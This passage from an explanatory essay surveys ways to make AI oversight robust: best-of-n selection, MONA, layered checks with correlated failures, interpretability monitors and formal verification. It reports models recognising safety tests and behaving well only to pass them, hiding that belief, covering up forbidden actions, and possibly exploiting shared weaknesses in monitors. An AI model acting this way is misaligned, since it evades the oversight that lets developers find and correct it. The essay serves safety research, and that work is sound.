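A judge that picks the best of several answers from an imitator can't choose a catastrophic one unless the imitator has written one. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic and the imitator writes 150, the chance that the judge chooses a catastrophic answer is at most 0.015%. Reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee, because it can make a once-rare answer common. But the bound only helps if the imitator very rarely writes catastrophic answers, and the risk accumulates. Over 10,000 such choices, the bound allows an average of up to 1.5 catastrophes. Picking the best of many answers also takes a lot of compute and can't produce anything that the imitator would never have written.

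Developers can also reduce what the main system gains by fooling its judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn a long plan whose last step deceives the judge. MONA, a Google DeepMind method from 2025, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is. The agent then has no incentive to take a preparatory step whose purpose the overseer can't see. But it also won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

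Isolating a testing tool is simpler. If developers don't need the tool to produce the training signal, they can keep the main system from querying it and keep its results out of training. In practice some selection pressure remains, because a developer who changes a model after every bad test result is indirectly selecting models that pass.

Fault tolerance is a good choice for anyone who doubts that machine learning systems will become robust in time, and it does little harm if they do. But it requires giving up some performance, and companies in a race may not give up much.

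### How far layered checks can help

Gleave and McLean also suggested using several different helpers, in the hope that at least one will notice a problem. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. Real checks often share weaknesses, for example because their developers trained them on the same data. If each check misses a share m of dangers, and a common cause makes all k checks miss together with probability s, then:

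Chance that all miss = s + (1 − s) × [ (m − s) / (1 − s) ]ᵏ

The first term is the shared failure. The second is the chance that the checks all fail separately when the shared cause is absent. For checks that each miss 10%, the results are:

| Share of each check's misses with a common cause | All 3 checks miss | All 5 checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
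| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If three checks each miss 10% of dangers and their misses are independent, the combined system misses 0.1%. If half of each check's misses share a cause, it misses about 5%, or 50 times as many. Adding two more checks of the same sort makes almost no difference. A developer would do better to replace one of the three with a different kind of check, such as a tool that examines the model's internal activity alongside two that examine its answers.

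Weaknesses shared between checks are more dangerous when a developer retries. Suppose a developer responds to each alarm by adjusting a flawed model until the alarm stops, without removing the flaw, and each new version has the same chance of passing every check. If the checks are independent and that chance is 0.1%, it takes about 693 versions to reach an even chance that at least one passes. If shared weaknesses raise the chance to 5%, it takes 14.

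Checks also raise false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly stops 5% of harmless requests, together they stop about 14%. None of these figures accounts for a main system that searches for the shared weakness. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so such a system could do better than chance.

### Inspecting a model's internals

A tool that reads a network's internal activity has an advantage over one that reads its answers, because a model has little direct control over its own weights. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has already helped correct at least one safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's standard alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers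 identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may be higher.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of the original's internal numbers in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry real information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

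That training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings by other methods. The describing model is also a learned helper, useful for investigation. But if developers trained a main system to produce reassuring descriptions, that system could learn to exploit flaws in the describing model.

FAR.AI has tested a milder use of internal readings, in which a lie detector helps the people who label a model's answers. By June 2026 it had found that undetected deception fell as models grew, provided the detector's training data covered the kinds of answers it was used on. The decline supports Greenblatt's expectation that scale will help, but the need for matching training data means that distribution shift is still a problem.

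### Seeking formal guarantees

People who think present methods can never be made robust have the most reason to look for proofs of safety. In 2024, for example, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI's plan avoids them. The AI that writes the plan would not have to be robust or trusted, because the verifier would check the plan.

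The difficulty shifts to the first two parts. Nobody can yet write down what it means for advice to harm society, whereas an engineer can state what it means for a bridge to carry a load. Randomised smoothing has the same limitation on a smaller scale, since its guarantee is valid but covers only pixel changes.

Proofs about ordinary software are advancing faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists work in which language models make formal software verification feasible on a much larger scale. Verified software could block many of the ways a thief might steal a model's weights, but it wouldn't show that the model has the right goals.

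### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, proposed to address misalignment through better oversight with AI assistance and training that covers difficult cases, backed by security measures in case the model is misaligned anyway. This layered strategy relies heavily on helper systems, so it depends on Greenblatt being at least partly right. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the plan alongside MONA and a project on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains flattery or a jailbreak.

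Funders are also backing a range of approaches. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas, including jailbreaks, the estimation of rare misbehaviour and alternatives to adversarial training. That July the UK AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

Gleave wrote in 2023 that he considered robustness largely intractable and was most excited by systems that don't need it. FAR.AI, which he leads, has since put much of its effort into measuring defences. In its 2026 leaderboard announcement, it was more hopeful, saying that known methods could fix every weakness it had found. The two positions are compatible because known methods can stop known attacks on a chatbot, while a judge that a powerful system optimises against has to withstand attacks nobody has seen.

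Interpretability research has changed most. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

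One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reported a similar loss of visibility between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out real cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic now runs monitors on its products based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

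The change makes sense if advanced AI is close, because a complete theory that arrives in ten years would be too late to help. But monitors built for present models may fail on later ones, and a deeper understanding is one of the few things that might let researchers predict this.

Some researchers think the field is giving up on that understanding too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks looked tangled mainly because of ordinary flaws in early designs and weak tools. In one older image network, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding a system's plans. But if the hypothesis holds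 for the largest language models, developers could inspect a system directly and rely less on a second learned system that the first might fool.
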